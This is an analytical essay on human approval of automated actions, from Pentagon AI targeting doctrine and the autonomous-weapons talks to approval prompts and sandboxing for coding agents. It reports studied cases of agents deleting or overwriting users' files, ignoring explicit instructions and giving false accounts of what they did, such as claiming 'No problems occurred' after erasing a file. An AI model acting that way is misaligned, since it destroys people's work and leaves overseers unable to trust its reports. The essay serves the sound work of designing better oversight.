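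The Pentagon did change another document that year without telling the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, describes a revised doctrine, approved in April, on how American forces pick targets. The doctrine envisages a move from the current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

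Moving from a rule that requires human consent to one that lets strikes go ahead unless a human objects would reverse what happens when the human isn't paying attention. Suppose an officer is watching her screen for 70 percent of proposed strikes and would stop every bad one she saw. If each strike needs her consent, the other 30 percent wait until she looks up. If strikes go ahead unless she objects, 30 percent of the bad ones go ahead, even though her judgement is just as good.

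According to the doctrine, relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official did not explain which decisions count as critical, which weakens the assurance.

Hegseth has also changed the incentives for some approvers. His memorandum of 28 September 2026 covers approval to field counter-drone systems but doesn't change the rules for using them in combat. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, any rejection must include a signed explanation and go to a joint task force. If an approver doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

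Requiring signed explanations for refusals raises *C*, the penalty for refusing in the earlier acceptance threshold, and makes an approver more likely to accept a request she has doubts about. This may be justified if slow approvals are leaving troops exposed to drones. The explanations could also show an inspector whether refusals had anything to do with the merits of the requests. The inspector would need signed explanations for approvals as well to learn the same about them.

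### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International rules on autonomous weapons are much less developed. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the states used its Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, to give a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

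Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The countries at the talks decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. This veto doesn't stop the weapons themselves, which every country can go on building while the talks continue.

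NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) points out that the agreement itself creates no new restrictions. Armies must still obey the law of war, which requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that complying is difficult with an autonomous weapon because its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

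The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would also ban weapons that people can't meaningfully control. "Meaningfully" could be as vague as "appropriate". A treaty could be more specific, for instance by requiring that an operator has seen a recent image of the target and can call off the attack. A fixed minimum time for every decision would be harder to justify, because it would prevent a ship's crew from shooting down a missile 15 seconds away.

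The European Union's AI Act has more detailed wording, though it doesn't apply to military systems. According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what it does. Mitchell and her colleagues object that such rules list what an overseer must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at every decision. Software agents are a good test of that objection because millions of people now supervise one.

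### How users treat approval prompts

A software agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions on a computer. A program called a harness runs the commands that the agent's language model produces. Before running a command, the harness can show the user an approval prompt, which is a request for consent. Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer many of these prompts.

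Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied what happens when this supervision fails. They collected 290 public reports, dated between February 2024 and March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. In 158 reports, an agent had done confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

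To classify the reports, they analysed 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then went through its labels themselves. Each report could have several causes. The model contributed to 168 reports, for example by deleting the wrong thing, and failures in the harness contributed to 218. The user's review contributed to 105:

- In 80 reports, actions had gone ahead on automatic approval. Some users switch on a setting, nicknamed "YOLO mode" after "you only live once", that lets every action through without a prompt.
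- In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative, because it showed a command without showing what the command would do to the user's files.

Of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had recovered the files, 40 percent involved permanent loss and another 29 percent took substantial effort to repair. In the cases where a report recorded how the agent responded, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68 percent of the time and gave a false account of events 11 percent of the time.

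We can't tell from these counts how risky automatic approval is. The 80 reports are about 28 percent of the total. We would expect that share if 28 percent of all coding-agent sessions ran on automatic approval and prompts made no difference. If only 5 percent of sessions did, automatic approval would look dangerous. People who post reports may also differ from other users, and the reports leave out the prompts that worked, because a user who spots a mistake and refuses has little reason to write about it.

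The study gives better evidence about why prompts fail. Zhong and colleagues describe users who would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. At ten seconds each, 300 prompts take 50 minutes, and the user had hoped to save much of that time by using an agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who keep approving prompts so that the agent will continue, and who gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and some of the evidence it cites is developers' own accounts of being bored.

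Companies that make harnesses can log every prompt and answer, and these logs would be a much better source for acceptance rates than public complaints. But a high acceptance rate proves as little here as it did for air strikes, and a rate that rises with experience would be just as ambiguous. If new users accept 80 of every 100 prompts and experienced users accept 97, the experienced users may have stopped reading the prompts. They may also have learned to give clearer instructions, so that the agent makes fewer bad requests, or to let the agent run while they watch and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

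To tell these explanations apart, a company would need to know how many bad requests each group let through. It could compare acceptance rates for requests that users later undid with the rates for requests they kept. It could also count how often users opened the details of a command before answering.

### A request to delete files

Suppose a developer asks an agent to free up space on her computer. After twenty minutes and sixty prompts, the harness shows her a command that would delete a folder called "old_results" and asks her to approve it.

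She learns little from the prompt except the folder's name. She needs to know what is in the folder, when someone last changed those files, and whether there is another copy. Version control keeps earlier versions of a project's files, but only the files that programmers have told it to track. They often leave out large files, yet they also often assume that they can restore anything. A folder of results from a month of experiments might therefore have no other copy.

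A command may not do what it appears to do. In one of the reports, an agent's command was meant to delete a file named "~". On many systems that character also stands for the user's home directory, and the command deleted that directory instead. An approval prompt that listed the files to be deleted would have exposed the mistake even to a user who didn't know the shorthand.

Unlike most approvers in the cases so far, the user has as much time as she wants. The folder can be deleted tomorrow, whereas a truck bomb may reach its target while an approver is thinking. She hurries because she has already answered sixty prompts and wants to finish her task. An agent could reduce this pressure by postponing the deletion and continuing with the rest of the work.

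Whether the user sees an approval prompt depends on what the harness counts as a deletion. Of the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, 44 percent involved overwriting files and 39 percent involved deleting them. Replacing a file's contents with a placeholder destroys them as thoroughly as deleting the file, so a rule that requires consent only for deletions would miss the largest group of cases. The user may also have consented in advance without realising it, by ticking "don't ask again" on an earlier, harmless deletion.

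If she refuses, the harness can block the command. That makes her refusal much harder to ignore than Akashi's or an Afghan officer's, provided the block applies to the folder and not only to the one command she saw. Instructions in plain language are far less reliable. In 56 of the 290 reports, the model had not followed an explicit instruction. Sometimes it disregarded the instruction, and sometimes the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's working text to make room during a long session.

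Her incentive to check a request depends mainly on how much she could lose. Suppose a sound deletion saves her one minute (*G* in the earlier threshold) and recreating lost results would take ten hours (*L*). Accepting without looking then makes sense only if more than 99.8 percent of such requests are sound (600/601). If she has a backup that takes five minutes to restore, the figure falls to 83 percent (5/6). If 99 percent of the agent's requests are sound, she loses an average of five minutes per request by accepting blindly without the backup, and saves nearly one minute with it.

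So a user who approves requests without checking them closely isn't necessarily careless, because she may have good backups. But she may be wrong about having a backup, and the folder may belong to a colleague, who would then lose the ten hours.

In a hypothetical version of this case, the harness covers 60 percent of destructive actions. The user sees only the command, notices 10 percent of the bad actions she is asked to approve, and refuses 90 percent of those she notices. Every refusal holds. The prompts then stop 5.4 percent of bad actions (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9). Making refusals firmer would not raise this figure, because they already always work. If a list of affected files lets her notice 60 percent, the prompts stop 32 percent. If the harness also covers overwriting, raising coverage to 95 percent, they stop 51 percent.

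### Four ways to ask for consent

The simplest design requires the user to approve every action. This gives the widest coverage but also requires the most attention, more than users can sustain. It also uses the same prompt for opening a text file as for deleting a folder, which trains users to give both the same answer.

**Approving a plan** replaces hundreds of prompts with one longer document. The user can think about the whole task, and she may notice that "remove obsolete files" needs a definition of "obsolete". But she consents before the agent has looked at the files. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Like approval of a free fire zone, approval of a plan depends on a forecast, which can turn out to be wrong because of what the agent finds halfway through.

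A harness can reduce this problem by enforcing the plan. If the plan lists twelve files for deletion, the software can let the agent delete those twelve and make it ask again before deleting a thirteenth. This requires a more detailed plan, which takes longer to read, and the agent will need to ask for approval again whenever the work doesn't go as expected.

**Limiting permissions in advance** works even when nobody is paying attention. The user or her employer decides which folders the agent can read, which it can change and which websites it can reach. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists ten principles for managing agents. The first is "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs, and the tenth is human oversight.

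It is hard to know beforehand what access a task will need. Zhong and colleagues found that rigid policies contributed to 130 of the 290 reports. Some policies were too loose and let agents overwrite anything in the project, including passwords and unsaved work. Others were too strict and blocked legitimate tasks until the user turned the protection off. A strict limit that people routinely turn off protects them less than a looser one that they leave on. One user, for example, disabled a safeguard against deletion so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

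**Asking only about consequential or irreversible actions** saves the user's attention for the decisions that need it. The Pentagon applies a version of this to its own programmers. Under rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Other AI-generated code must still pass review and testing identical or similar to that for human-written code.

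How much this design helps depends on how well the software sorts the actions. In an invented example, a session has 200 actions, one of them harmful, and the user spends a total of ten minutes on prompts. She can give each action three seconds, or give a full minute to each of the ten that the software picks out. If her chance of noticing the harm within *t* seconds is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/30), three seconds gives her about a 10 percent chance and a minute gives her 86 percent. If the software includes the harmful action among its ten 80 percent of the time, she catches it in 69 percent of sessions. If the software included it only 11 percent of the time, she would still catch it about as often as if she were asked about every action.

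This calculation probably overstates the design's benefits, because it assumes that a user who sees ten prompts will spend a minute on each and that people will keep checking whether the software sorts actions correctly. The user never sees the actions the software leaves out, so a sorting fault could last for months.

Developers can also make more actions reversible, so that fewer of them need consent beforehand. Zhong and colleagues built a system called YoloFS that does this for files:

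1. The agent's changes go into a separate holding area, and the user's real files stay as they were.
2. After each command, the system records what changed, so that the agent can detect an unexpected effect and undo it.
3. If the agent tries to open something sensitive, such as a password file, the system blocks the attempt and asks the user. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so this decision can't wait.
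4. At the end, the user sees the overall changes and either accepts or discards them. The agent can do neither.

In tests of the system, 11 tasks had hidden destructive side effects, and agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so they stayed in the holding area for the user to judge. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, as often as without the system, and users had to answer fewer questions.

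Eleven tasks are too few for a precise estimate, since eight successes are compatible with a true rate of about 40 to 94 percent. The test also shows only that users would have a chance to reject the remaining changes. Changes that looked right to the agent may well look right to a user in a hurry to finish, and the final list could contain hundreds of files. But the user would at least be judging what had actually happened to her files, which the original prompts didn't show.

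| Design | Main cost | How harm gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Hundreds of interruptions | The user stops reading, or can't tell what a command will do |
| Approve a plan | Careful reading before the facts are in | The agent departs from the plan, or the plan is vague |
| Limit permissions in advance | Set-up time and blocked work | Damage inside the limits, or a user who switches them off |
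| Ask only about consequential actions | Software that sorts actions correctly | An action in the wrong category |
| Hold changes for final review | Reading a long list at the end | A hurried review, or effects outside the user's files |

For the developer in the example, the best choice is probably a combination of fixed limits, a holding area and prompts. Fixed limits could block the agent's access to passwords and other people's folders. Her own deleted files could go to the holding area, and she would approve the deletion once, at the end, from a list of those files. The agent would prompt her during the session only for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or paying a bill. These prompts would be rare, and she would have a reason to look at each one.

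### Where the military comparison fails

A harness can enforce a refusal more easily than almost any approver in war. It withholds something the action requires, as the coded lock on a nuclear bomb does, and unlike a supplier of rocket coordinates, it loses nothing by refusing. The conditions that limited Akashi and the Afghan officers therefore matter less, and whether approval controls the decision depends more on what the user knows and whether she is paying attention.

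Users can also undo some of an agent's actions, which commanders seldom can. If the agent moves items to a holding area instead of deleting them, the user can decide whether to approve the deletion later, with better information. This advantage ends when the agent's actions reach beyond the user's own machine. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines agents that deal with other organisations' agents. Failures there can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls cover. If an agent sends a wrong order to a supplier and the supplier's agent acts on it, the user can't simply undo the order.

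Software can also keep a complete record. Investigators of the Baghuz strike had to compare video, logs and memories years later. A file system can record each change as it happens, along with each request and answer, so that an inspector could see what the user saw before she consented. The record has to come from something other than the agent, because agents sometimes give false accounts. In one report, an agent claimed "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Complete logs also have drawbacks, since they can contain passwords and let an employer watch how long each employee spends on every decision.

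The volume of approvals appears to be a bigger problem with agents than with military targets. The highest figure for Iran was 1,000 targets in a day for a whole military command, while one programmer may face hundreds of prompts in a morning. The problem grows with the number of agents. A person supervising ten agents that each ask 20 questions an hour has 18 seconds for each question and no time for anything else. The failures examined in Reid and colleagues' report include oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

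The user of an agent also differs from most military approvers because she set the task herself, so she is in effect reviewing a request that came indirectly from her. A headquarters that reviews a strike usually has somewhat different aims from the unit that requested it, which gives it a reason to look for faults. Mitchell and colleagues describe the user as having to pursue her own goal and oversee the system at the same time.

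Careless approval of an agent's actions matters little when only the user's own files are at risk, because she bears the loss and can decide how much care they deserve. If the files belong to customers or colleagues, someone who would bear the loss should have a say. A company could require a database's owner to approve its deletion, in addition to the person who wants it deleted. This would bring back some of the delay that agents are supposed to remove, and the owner may know less about the task, but these drawbacks seem acceptable for a few deletions a month.

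The approver's knowledge may also decline as she uses the system. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening to people who supervise agents. A developer who wrote the code that produced "old_results" would probably remember whether the folder mattered, but if an agent wrote the code and named the folder, she may never have known. The experiments on automation bias lasted minutes, so they couldn't detect this kind of loss. Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and keep up their skills in the work itself. All of these measures take paid hours, which reduces the savings from using agents.

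Testing approvers with deliberately faulty requests is much safer with software than with air strikes. A company needs only a holding area from which it can restore any files that a user wrongly agrees to delete. It could add one faulty request a week to each user's queue and measure how many people catch it under each of the designs above. Users would see slightly more prompts, and some would resent the test. But after a few months the company would know whether its approval prompts were stopping anything. No armed force has been able to show this about its own approvals from a record of signatures.
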